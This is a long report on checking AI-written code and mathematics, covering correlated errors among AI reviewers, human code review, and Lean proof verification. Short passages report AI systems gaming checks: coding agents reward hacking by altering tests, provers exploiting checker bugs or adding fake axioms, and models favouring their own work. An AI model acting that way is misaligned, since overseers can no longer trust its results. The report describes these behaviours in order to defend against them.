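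This problem was known long before language models. Engineers had hoped to make software more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and taking the majority output. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a missile-defence problem, and the researchers ran each program on a million random inputs. The programs were individually very reliable, and six never failed. But on 1,255 inputs at least two programs failed together, about ten times as often as independent failures would predict. Some programmers had made equivalent mistakes even though they had worked separately. The experiment shows that multiplying the failure rates makes a second version look far better than it is, though it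 doesn't show that a second version is useless.

Coding agents can share mistakes in the same way, as they did in the smallest-circle problem. Several studies have measured how often language models do this on other tasks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. More accurate models made the same errors more often, even after the researchers accounted for models that had the same developer. Some of that agreement could come from mistakes in the answer key, because good models would then all give the correct answer and be marked wrong.

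Shared mistakes also distort AI grading. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark another's, models weaker than the marker scored too high, because their wrong answers counted as right whenever the marker had made the same mistake.

Asking more models does not necessarily fix this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of 15 models chose the right answer, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. Weaker models in the vote, rather than shared errors, may explain some of that shortfall.

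*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an even higher figure for forecasts, with an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. It gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. However, forecasting errors partly overlap for a reason unrelated to training, because every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction when an unlikely event happens. So the figure is a poor estimate of how often two code reviewers would miss the same bug.

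Gorbett and colleagues ran the study closest to the checker's situation. They had pairs of open-weight models judge whether fixed claims were true, and counted how often both accepted a false one. Based on the models' written answers, this happened for 13.3% of false claims, and the correlation between the two models' errors was 0.25. They did not test one model reviewing another's work, where the share may be higher.

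They also tested whether it helps to pair models from different families, such as those of two developers. They used probes, which are simple classifiers that read a verdict from a model's internal activity. With one kind of probe, mixing families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so which models were paired mattered far more than whether they came from different families.

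### When a model reviews its own work

A model can also favour its own work, which is a separate problem from shared blind spots. It could notice every flaw in two reports and still rank its own first. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, which found that more capable models were no less biased towards their own work and could be more biased.

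In Epoch AI's November 2026 tests, Hong likewise found that models preferred their own output to better human work. This bias matters more for a research plan or a risk report, where the reviewer's opinion may be the only check, than for code with good tests, which passes or fails whatever the reviewer thinks. A manager should give little weight to an AI's claim that its analysis is better than a colleague's.

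Yet firms commonly let AI systems review their own code. LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe. Of these, 47% said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review code that those agents wrote (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*). CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and has an interest in results that show human reviewers falling behind, such as the finding that 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software.

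In the same survey, 82% of respondents said developers still review most or all AI-generated code by hand before merging it, and 74% said a person always or usually verifies what an AI reviewer flags. Verifying the flags removes false alarms but doesn't catch errors the AI missed. Only 22% said their organisations track the defects that get past review, so most can't directly tell how many there are.

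### Getting a more independent check

The evidence supports letting a second AI take over the line-by-line reading of short programs that have a complete written specification. For changes to large systems, it supports using an AI reviewer as an extra check. Both uses still require checking the specification against the contract or the drawing.

The reviewer should start in a fresh session, without the conversation in which the first AI wrote the code. It should get the original request, the code and, for the lease program, the lease, but not the first AI's explanation. If the first AI wrote there that rent arrives at the end of the year, the reviewer may confirm that the code matches the explanation and miss the error. A fresh session of the same model is still only a partly independent check, because repeated runs of one agent tend to produce nearly the same wrong fix.

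The second AI should write tests from the specification before it sees the code. A failed test is better evidence than a critical comment because anyone can run it again. But the tests need checking too. Bhati cites research in which many tests written by coding agents mostly displayed what the program did and included few statements of what it should do. Hamidi and colleagues found that hiding the code helped only slightly in their experiment, so for important results a person should confirm a few expected answers by hand.

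Bhati also describes a tool at Meta that kept generated tests only if they built, passed reliably and increased coverage. Engineers accepted 73% of the tests it recommended. That filter makes sense for adding tests to code that already works, but on new code it could discard a test that fails because the program is wrong.

Using a different model for the review is worthwhile, but accuracy matters more. If another company's model typically misses twice as many errors, it may leave more of them undetected than a second copy of the better model would. When two models are about equally accurate, the one from a different family is the better choice, especially since the model that produced the work is then not judging its own output.

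The tests should stay in place across revisions, and the AI that writes the code should not be able to change them. Otherwise it may pass them by altering them or finding some other shortcut. Bhati cites an evaluation of very long coding tasks in which 13.8% of runs showed reward hacking, where an agent gets a good score without doing the task as intended. When a new error turns up in use, the team should add a test for it to catch any later revision that brings it back.

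Finally, a team should measure how many errors its reviewer catches in the kind of work the team does. General rankings are a poor substitute. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores, but Hong found them 17 percentage points apart on Epoch's own tasks. A team could give both reviewers a mix of 50 programs that each contain a known error and 50 that people have checked carefully. If each reviewer misses 10 errors and both miss the same 6, the pair misses 12%, and the team doesn't need to estimate a correlation. The correct programs show how many false alarms to expect. The known errors should include misread requirements as well as coding mistakes, and the team should repeat the trial whenever the model or its instructions change.

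Gorbett and colleagues describe another check that doesn't need known answers. They ask the reviewer about a claim and its opposite in separate sessions, such as "the program discounts the first payment" and "the program does not discount the first payment". A reviewer that accepts both must be wrong about one. When they tested two models with such pairs, between 30% and 78% of the errors shared by the models' written answers showed up as contradictions. The check missed the rest because both models consistently accepted the false claim and rejected the true one.

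## What people find and miss when they review AI-written code

A person reviewing a program may well miss more errors than an AI reviewer that misses a third of them. In two experiments from the 1990s, people working alone found 23% of the errors in code and 63% of those in a spreadsheet. Recent experiments on the review of AI code have mostly measured other things, such as how long reviewers look at it or how they rate it, so the old figures are still the best guide to how much one careful reader will find.

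### How many errors a careful reader finds

Much of the early evidence comes from code inspection, a formal method in which a team reads through a program looking for errors. Michael Fagan developed it at IBM in the 1970s. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (2016) reports that such teams typically find 60–80% of the errors in a module, and estimates that one person would find only 20–40%.

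Two experiments compared individuals with teams of three. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) describes one by Johnson and Tjahjono, who planted errors in code. *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008) describes one by Panko, in which students looked for errors in a spreadsheet. The last column of the table shows what three people would find between them if they missed errors independently. In the code experiment, individuals missed 77% of the errors, so all three would miss 0.77³, or 46%, of them.

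| Experiment | One person found | A team of three found | Three people would find if their misses were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson and Tjahjono (1997), code | 23% | 44% | 54% |
| Panko (1999), spreadsheet | 63% | 83% | 95% |

Both teams fell short of the figures in the last column, probably because some errors are hard for everyone to see, which also limits pairs of AI reviewers. Meeting as a group may add little. *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction* (2008) had students work alone, then calculated the share of errors every possible group of three would have corrected by combining their results. The average was 81%, close to the 83% for Panko's groups, which also gained only by pooling what their members had already found. Three reviewers could therefore read separately and combine their lists.

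*Thinking is Bad* (2008) notes that people find fewer errors the faster they inspect, and recommends inspecting no more than about 200 lines of code, for no more than about two hours. Panko's students needed about 45 minutes to inspect a spreadsheet with only about 20 different formulas, and they missed more of the errors in long formulas. If 200 lines take the full two hours, someone who reviews code for six hours a day gets through 600 lines, which a coding agent can write in minutes.

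*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compares human and AI reviewers on 1,000 changes to open-source software, each with a bug that people later confirmed. In half of the changes, human reviewers had found the bug before the project accepted the change. In the other half, the bug was found only afterwards. Claude Opus 5, limited to its five most important comments, found 79.6% of the bugs that reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. People and the AI each caught bugs that the other missed, which is a good reason to use both.

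In the same study, the AI reviewers' performance fell by up to 25.5% on private code from one large company, partly because more of the bugs there depended on knowledge of the project that the changed lines did not contain. People may add most by finding bugs of this kind. The test didn't count false alarms, so it doesn't show how much time a person would spend dismissing wrong comments.

### Why reviewers accept wrong answers

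Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it enough. If it were strong in code review, people would approve faulty code more readily when they knew an AI had written it. Several experiments have tested this by changing only the label on a piece of code, and their results differ.

In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled parts as AI-generated. Participants spent longer looking at the labelled parts, up to 60% longer when the code was more complex. The length of their eye movements, which the researchers used to measure thoroughness, did not change. The files contained planted faults, but the researchers did not assess whether participants found them, so it is unclear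 whether the extra time helped.

In a larger experiment, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, asked 447 Microsoft engineers to review four short pieces of code. A note that the author had used AI made no detectable difference to their ratings of the code or its author, but engineers rated the same code as lower in quality, less readable and less secure when they thought a junior colleague had written it. Some participants left no comment even on code with planted bugs, so partway through the study the researchers began requiring at least one comment.

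Other reviewers distrust AI code regardless of its quality. *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (2026) asked 111 Master's students and 14 professionals to choose between fixes for security flaws. Participants abandoned fixes they had chosen once they learned that an AI had written them. The Microsoft engineers showed no such prejudice, perhaps because almost all of them used AI to write code themselves.

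The complexity of the code seems to matter more than its label. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) summarises an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept code changes. The label had no statistically supported effect, but developers accepted more of the incorrect changes when the code was more complex. A team can act on this by asking for simpler code, which is easier than changing how its reviewers feel about AI.

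An AI reviewer's comments can also steer a person's attention. Yang and colleagues describe a controlled study in which expert developers received AI-written reviews. The developers found more minor problems with the reviews than without them, but no more serious ones, and they saved no time. People may therefore do better to read important code before looking at the AI's comments, although the study does not appear to have tested the order.

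In a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues, people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias (cited in Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*). If that holds for code, requiring someone to sign off could improve the review, provided that person has enough time to do it.

Many developers say they don't read AI-generated code closely. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a survey of 116 people, 25% said they thoroughly read every line before running it. Another 45% read it but expected to miss subtle errors, and 30% skimmed it or ran it immediately. All but one had accepted AI code that later turned out to have a subtle bug. Those who read more carefully reported such bugs less often (a correlation of −0.53, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship). The survey relies on self-reports,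 so it can't prove that careful reading prevented the bugs.

*What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) proposes an experiment that would directly measure how well developers detect defects in agent-written changes. Developers would see the changed lines either alone or with one of three additions: the original prompt, a short explanation or the full record of the agent's session. The experiment would record the defects found, the false alarms and the time taken.

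### More objections but fewer reversals at Google

The largest study of what happens to AI code in practice comes from Google. In *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production*, Tran, Lewis and colleagues (2026) tracked 3.52 million code changes between April 2025 and April 2026. Over that year, the AI-written share of code whose authorship they could trace rose from 29% to 69%. They compared the outcomes of AI-written and human-written changes in C++, a language programmers often use for programs that must run fast.

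| Outcome | AI-written changes relative to human-written ones |
|---|---|
| Objections that the author must resolve before the change can go in (blocking threads) | 1.92 times |
| All review comments | 1.39 times |
| Rounds of review | 1.24 times |
| Time until the change goes in | 1.19 times |
| Build failures | about 1.3 times |
| Reverts, in which someone undoes the change afterwards | about 0.9 times |

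The median AI-written change was 89 lines long, compared with 33 for human-written ones, and the study's ratios do not adjust for this difference. A change 2.7 times as long attracted 1.92 times as many blocking threads, so reviewers may have objected less often per line, though this comparison is rough because some changes were much longer than the median. A blocking thread can also concern style or design rather than an error. The study therefore doesn't show that AI code has twice as many errors, or that reviewers catch them.

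The low revert rate is encouraging but needs similar care. Automatic tests also stop faulty changes, so the rate doesn't measure how many errors human reviewers caught. Reverts count only the problems that someone noticed and chose to fix by undoing the change. If a program calculates the wrong rent without showing an error, nobody reverts the change until they discover the mistake, and then they may correct the formula instead. AI-written changes also contained a larger share of new code, which may be less likely to break existing features.

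Some inefficient code did get through review. Relative to its level at the start of the year, processor use by functions written mostly by AI ended the year about 5% higher than that of functions written mostly by people. Memory use ended about 8% higher. AI code more often copied data unnecessarily and used its own loops where a faster library function was available. Such code gives the right answer, so there is little reason to revert it, but the company pays for the waste every time the code runs.

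The study shows that AI code can pass through a demanding system of tests and human review without being reverted more often than human code, but that reviewers spend more time on each change. A company with weaker tests shouldn't expect the same revert rate.

### Patches that pass the tests but not the maintainers

Maintainers decide which changes an open-source project accepts. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), a study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compares maintainers' judgement with automatic tests. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test in which AI agents fix real problems in open-source projects. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed AI-written patches without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. The Decoder puts the number of AI patches at 296.

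The maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. The agents in METR's sample dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, so current ones would probably do better. The changes were also small. Human-written fixes for the same tasks averaged about 17 lines, so the volume of code can't explain the maintainers' objections.

Maintainers sometimes refuse good patches, so a refusal does not prove that the code is wrong. LeadDev reports that when METR gave the maintainers human-written patches known to be good, they approved only 68% of them. METR's estimate of one half is already adjusted for the rate at which they refused good human work.

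METR found that the reasons for refusal included poor code quality, damage to unrelated code and failures of the main function. Someone who needs one correct calculation may tolerate poor quality, but the other two problems make the result unusable. A team that will maintain the code for years has reason to care about all three. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites a separate study of 600 rejected changes by AI agents, where the reasons included misunderstood instructions and unwanted features. A test suite will often miss an unwanted feature because it can work perfectly.

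### How reviewers are coping

In August and September 2026, Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of the 202 who answered the question, 140 agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code that agents write. More than half found it hard to review large changes, and 51% found it hard to spot problems in plausible-looking code. This is consistent with the LeadDev survey, in which most respondents said developers still review AI code by hand, since developers can keep reviewing by hand while falling behind.

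Respondents most often reviewed the output by comparing it with the requirements (63%) or inspecting the changed lines (56%). Only 38% reported relying on automatic tests, and 21% asked another developer. Such limited use of tests and second reviewers is questionable, because tests can run after every change and a second person can find errors that the first one misses.

Reviewing the finished code also doesn't check every action an agent took while writing it. An agent may ask permission to run a command or open a file, and a command that deletes data may leave no trace in the code. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of other developers. The difference was not statistically significant.

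Reviewers say they handle AI code differently from human code. Rahman and colleagues asked 239 practitioners the same questions about AI-written and human-written pull requests, which are proposed changes that others can discuss before a project accepts them. The table shows some of the largest differences.

| What reviewers reported | Human-written code | AI-written code |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high trust at the start | 52.7% | 15.5% |
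| Approve mainly because tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Approve mainly because they can reason through the critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Block approval while part of the change remains uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Rewrite some of the logic to check it | 11.1% | 20.5% |

These habits are sensible, but people may follow them less than they report. The survey asked about both kinds of code side by side, which encourages respondents to contrast them. The engineers in Butler's experiment didn't distinguish between them when rating actual code. The reasons people gave are more informative. Of the 158 who explained why AI code was harder to approve, 40.5% mentioned missing knowledge of the project or its field. A human author can usually explain why a change suits the rest of the system, but someone who prompted an AI may not know.

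Public records give mixed evidence of a decline in review. Bodkin and colleagues examined between 54,000 and 162,000 accepted pull requests per quarter in open-source AI projects. For changes with no sign of AI use, the share reviewed by a person other than the author stayed at about 80% from early 2024 to mid-2026. The share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes with signs of AI use, but this gap disappeared when the researchers weighted contributors equally, so a few very active contributors seem to account for it.

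In early 2024, people reviewed about half of the changes from accounts that submit at least 300 accepted changes in a quarter. By 2026, they reviewed fewer than 30%. Many of these accounts are probably automated. Among projects that were active throughout, the recent figure was around 40%, so part of the fall comes from changes in which projects the sample includes.

Reviewers also leave fewer comments per line of code. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 46% of the early-2024 level for changes without signs of AI use and to 36% for AI-assisted changes. Over the same period, the typical regular contributor nearly tripled the amount of code they submitted. Reviewers may be paying less attention, as Bodkin and colleagues suspect, but fewer comments could also mean that the code was cleaner or that an AI reviewer had already raised the problems.

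AI systems already do much of the visible reviewing. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), 57.6% of the reviewed pull requests by AI agents had reviews only from other AI systems, 8.1% only from people, and the rest from both. About a quarter of the human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, so a human comment does not always mean that someone independently checked the code. But a maintainer may also read a change carefully and leave no comment.

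### Shipping code that no person has read

Some people who build AI systems have largely stopped reading the code. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Another OpenAI researcher, known as roon, said people were still reading the code about one model generation earlier, but now have to ask one AI to read another's output.

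The main reason for giving up reading AI-written code is speed. Anthropic has predicted that human review will become the bottleneck in AI development if people can't review code as fast as its Claude models write it. It may also be reasonable to give up reading where reviewers catch few of the errors. If one person finds a quarter of the errors in a long change, the same hours might be better spent on tests that will run again after every later change.

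Some developers rely on other checks instead of reading the code. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, has described a series of steps towards full automation and placed the company on the third. At that step, AI systems review the code automatically, the team controls what information reaches the agents, and people step in only when something unusual happens. At the fourth, hundreds or thousands of agents run at once and Claude starts most of them. Other developers rely on tests. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that some treated passing tests as a guarantee that agents' code was correct, because the code was hard to review.

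Some evidence suggests that checks during the work catch errors. *Between the Commits* (2026) examined the working records of a program written entirely by Claude. In 15 of 105 cases where Claude wrote code, it made an error and corrected it before saving the change to the project's history. Eight of the errors were in the tests, four were in the program itself, and three were failures to update tests after a correct change. The count covers only errors that were caught, so it does not show how many remained.

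Teams that stop reading the code AI writes for them may also lose the ability to deal with failures. One Anthropic employee described days when everything broke and they realised they no longer knew what they had been doing. None of these accounts compares how many defects reached users before and after a team stopped reading its code, so the argument for stopping is based on time saved rather than measured reliability.

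Yang and colleagues considered whether software projects are ready for a "lights-off" factory, in which AI both writes and reviews code with little or no human supervision. They conclude that people are still needed because the best AI reviewer missed more than 20% of the bugs that people had found. This finding supports keeping people involved in important changes, but not having them read everything, since the AI reviewers also found most of the bugs that people had missed. Shipping unread code is easiest to defend when a failure would be obvious and easy to undo, as with the layout of an internal web page. It is much harder to defend for a program like the lease valuation, where the wrong answer looks as plausible as the right one.

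Bodkin and colleagues propose a safeguard for teams that no longer read every change. An independent auditor picks a recent piece of work and asks the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they can't, they must stop building on it until they can. If a team couldn't explain a quarter of its work, 17 randomly chosen audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one such case. If the share were 5%, the auditor would need 90 audits for the same chance. The proposal is untested. Being able to explain a program doesn't prove that it's right, but an audit would show whether anyone could repair it.

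### A review procedure

Even when a result is important enough for a person to review, the automatic checks should run first. The evidence supports each step below separately, but none of these studies tested them as a complete procedure.

The reviewer should first check the requirement against its original source. For the lease program, that means reading the lease to see when the rent is due and whether the tenant can leave early. The prompt is a useful guide to what the AI was asked to do, and 14 of the 32 participants in Khojah's experiment used it this way. But the prompt may omit the tenant's right to leave early. In Wu's survey, 65% of developers said they stepped in when an agent misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, the most common reason given.

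Next, the reviewer should read the tests before the code, for the same reason that acceptance criteria should come before the output. For each important test, the reviewer should ask where the expected answer came from and which mistakes would make the test fail. This is especially important where people treat passing tests as a guarantee. In *Between the Commits*, more than half of the errors that Claude corrected were in the tests.

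The reviewer should then recompute by hand one case small enough to do in a minute. At an interest rate of 5%, a two-year lease with €100,000 due at the start of each year is worth €100,000 plus €100,000/1.05, or €195,238. A program that puts the payments at the end of each year returns €185,941. An interest rate of zero would not reveal this error, because the correct program and the faulty one would both return €200,000.

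Reviewers should spend most of their remaining time on interfaces, where one part of a program passes information to another, and on the assumptions behind the code. AI reviewers do worst when a bug depends on something outside the changed lines, so a person who knows the system can add most there. Suppose another program supplies the interest rate as 5, meaning 5%, but the lease program is written to take 0.05. The lease program will discount at 500% a year and value the ten-year lease at €120,000, yet each program may pass its own tests. The reviewer can ask the AI to list every assumption about units, dates and missing data, then check the list against the contract and the neighbouring programs. The list may be incomplete, so the reviewer should also follow at least one real input all the way through.

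The reviewer should send back a change that is too long. The old limit of about 200 lines is a reasonable starting point, and *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* advises individuals to stop after about an hour because concentration fades. A quarter of the AI-written C++ changes at Google were longer than 230 lines. The AI should divide a long change by purpose, so that each part has its own requirement and tests. Cutting it every 200 lines would make it harder to understand. Two people should review a very important result separately before comparing notes, and neither needs to see the author's rank.

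The team should measure what share of errors its reviewers catch by planting known ones, much as mutation testing does for tests. Suppose a manager hides 40 errors in changes over several months and the reviewers find 24. The estimated detection rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 45% to 74%. If those reviewers then find three genuine errors in a new program, about two more probably remain, assuming that genuine errors are as hard to find as the planted ones. The planted errors should therefore include misread requirements, as they did in a trial of AI reviewers. The reviewers should know that the team plants errors, but not where. The manager must keep a list of the planted errors and remove any that the reviewers miss before the code goes into use.

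Reviewers can also use planted errors as practice. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) added bugs to correct AI-written code in exercises for 917 programming students, who said the task was useful practice and made them more careful. The students could see which tests had failed, so the exercise trained them to repair errors more than to notice them. Reviewers at work often get no such warning, so a team's own exercises should not show which tests fail. A team that also records the length of each change and the time spent reviewing it can see where its detection rate starts to fall and set its limit on the size of changes there.

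## Checking mathematical results

The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis is 17 million lines long. One person reading it at the recommended pace for inspecting code, 200 lines in two hours, would need 170,000 hours, or more than 90 years of full-time work. The people who maintain Lean and its library certified the proof within about a day of its release on 20 November 2026, without anyone having to read every step, because a program had checked the steps.

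Mathematical results can also be prose proofs, written in words and formulas, or computed answers, such as a number or a list of solutions. No program can check a prose proof with the same certainty, and a computed answer often comes without a proof.

### What a proof assistant leaves to people

A theorem in Lean consists of a statement and a proof. The author, whether a person or an AI, usually writes the proof as a series of commands, which Lean turns into a complete record of logical steps. Lean's kernel accepts the record only if every step follows Lean's rules. Even if the software that produced the record is full of mistakes, the kernel should reject any wrong step.

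Formal proofs used to be rare because they took so much work. For example, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which is about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). In September 2026, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had generated in 11 days.

The kernel guarantees that the statement follows from the axioms, which are the assumptions Lean accepts without proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs only three standard axioms. An AI could add an axiom that asserts the theorem, and then prove the theorem in one line. It could also leave a gap marked "sorry", which Lean allows so that people can work on unfinished proofs. One command lists every axiom behind a theorem, including any "sorry", so a person can rule out both tricks without reading the proof.

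The formal statement needs more thought. In the Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. The theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. Buzzard's version uses Lean's natural numbers, which include zero, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample. Lean accepts this version as a well-formed statement, although it would reject any proof of it. This is a misformalisation, a formal statement that differs in meaning from the original mathematical one.

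A statement also depends on the definitions of its terms. Lean's main mathematical library, Mathlib, contains more than 100,000 definitions that experts have reviewed, so a theorem on a well-covered topic may take only a line or two to state. Other topics need far more code. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, relies on over 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib.

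The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups. The theorem's formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions outside Mathlib, which would take an expert 56 hours to read at 100 lines an hour. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list.

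Buzzard considers a proof the strongest evidence that this statement is right. A proof should rule out a wrong definition that leaves a real group off the list, because the theorem would then be false and Lean should reject every proof of it. But a proof doesn't rule out a definition that is too broad, because a list that includes too much is easier to prove complete.

Of 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 had code that left out the paper's main result. One of these papers proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the main result in these cases, so anyone who wants to rely on the code has to check which theorem it proves.

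### The Riemann hypothesis, checked in about a day

The Riemann hypothesis says that every zero of the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed, has real part 1/2, apart from the "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, found a proof with Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) points out that Alpöge released it only as Lean source code, with a four-page note and no paper, so a referee had no prose argument to read.

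Buzzard's post, which had appeared eight days earlier, sets out four questions to ask about any Lean proof, particularly an AI-generated one. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) answers all four.

**Is the statement correct?** Mathlib already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis that experts in Lean and number theory had vetted: if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor a trivial zero, then the real part of s is 1/2. A number theorist can compare this with a textbook in a few minutes. Other people wrote it before the proof existed, so Alpöge and Claude could not adjust it to suit their proof.

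**Does the code compile?** Dozens of people compiled Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem without errors and obtained the same exported proof. Compiling it takes a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at the proof, his computer ran out of memory. He declined to make any claims about the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

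**Does it prove that statement?** A theorem called "riemannHypothesis" could prove something else if the project had changed a definition. Volunteers therefore wrote the statement in a separate file that relied only on Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched this statement. Andrew Sutherland of MIT also confirmed that all 8,322 Mathlib files in the project were identical to the official ones, and he recorded a series of checks in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026).

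Lean's kernel and several other checkers accepted the proof. They worked on an export, a plain data file of about 62 gigabytes, so that malicious code in the project could not interfere. On Sutherland's machines, the checker nanoda took 28 minutes and con-leche took just over three.

Some checks took longer. On the first evening, Lean's own kernel was still checking the export, although it had already accepted every file in a separate run. Older versions of two checkers had stopped without a result because they did not support one kind of definition in the proof. Rubinstein reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that a separate check at the University of Waterloo finished on 21 November with no errors.

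Sutherland and Rubinstein both used Claude Code to run their checks, so the AI that helped find the proof also helped test it. That matters little here, because ordinary programs produced the results, and many other people ran those programs too. Anyone with a fast machine and about 50 gigabytes of memory can repeat the con-leche check in a few minutes.

### Why several checkers were needed

A bug in Lean's kernel could let a false proof through. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem about sequences of whole numbers. The proof had no gaps and Lean accepted it, but it exploited a kernel bug. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan used the same bug to write a short proof of a contradiction, from which any statement follows. Lean's creator says the developers pushed a fix one hour after the bug was reported (de Moura, 2026,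 *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*).

Kumar's file had also passed nanoda, an independent checker written by a different author in a different programming language. The nanoda version used was a week old and had an unrelated bug, since fixed, that made it wrongly accept the same step Lean had failed to check. De Moura still considers independent checkers worthwhile, because the false proof needed two separate bugs to pass, but users must keep every checker up to date.

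A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as Lean because its developer copied the design of that part of the kernel. A second checker adds less when its errors are correlated with the first's, as with two AI reviewers. Within days of the fix, an AI specialised in cybersecurity found more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) lists three further weaknesses that AI testing exposed and the developers fixed.

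*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes four additional checkers that now come with Lean. Under close supervision, Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, and a proof that its method can't accept a contradiction. Compiling con-leche could still introduce a mistake, so the developers also made con-ron, a version in another language that uses a different compiler. The proof relies on Lean's official kernel and on the consistency of set theory, which is slightly circular, but a false theorem would now have to pass several quite different programs.

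It is unclear how often an AI would exploit such a bug without being asked. Breitner, who supervised the work on con-leche, had not seen a case when writing *Riemann con leche* (2026). But *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes at least three apparent proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 that depended on a bug outside the kernel. A search command had reported success although the kernel had not checked the theorem. Training that rewards accepted proofs can teach a model to use such a loophole, even if no one intends it.

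The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* therefore treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious and recommends the stricter checks for them. Using these checks is sensible even if sabotage is very unlikely, because they take mostly computer time rather than human time.

### When a valid proof has the wrong statement

Misformalisation is more common than kernel bugs, and running more checkers won't reveal it. *ProofVMM* (Mickus and Petkevičius, 2026), a scheme for grading Lean proofs, illustrates it with the inequality between the geometric and arithmetic means. For any non-negative numbers a and b, the square root of ab is at most (a + b)/2. For 2 and 8, the square root of the product is 4 and the average is 5.

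The first three rows of the table give their versions of the theorem, and the last row shows what happens if the author forgets the condition altogether.

| Condition in the Lean statement | Is there a valid proof? | What the statement covers |
|---|---|---|
| a and b are both at least 0 | Yes | The inequality as mathematicians mean it |
| a and b are both at least 1 | Yes | Only part of it, leaving out pairs such as ¼ and 1 |
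| a + b is at least 0 | Yes | The whole inequality, plus meaningless cases such as 10 and −1 |
| None | No | False cases such as −1 and −1, where the root is 1 and the average is −1 |

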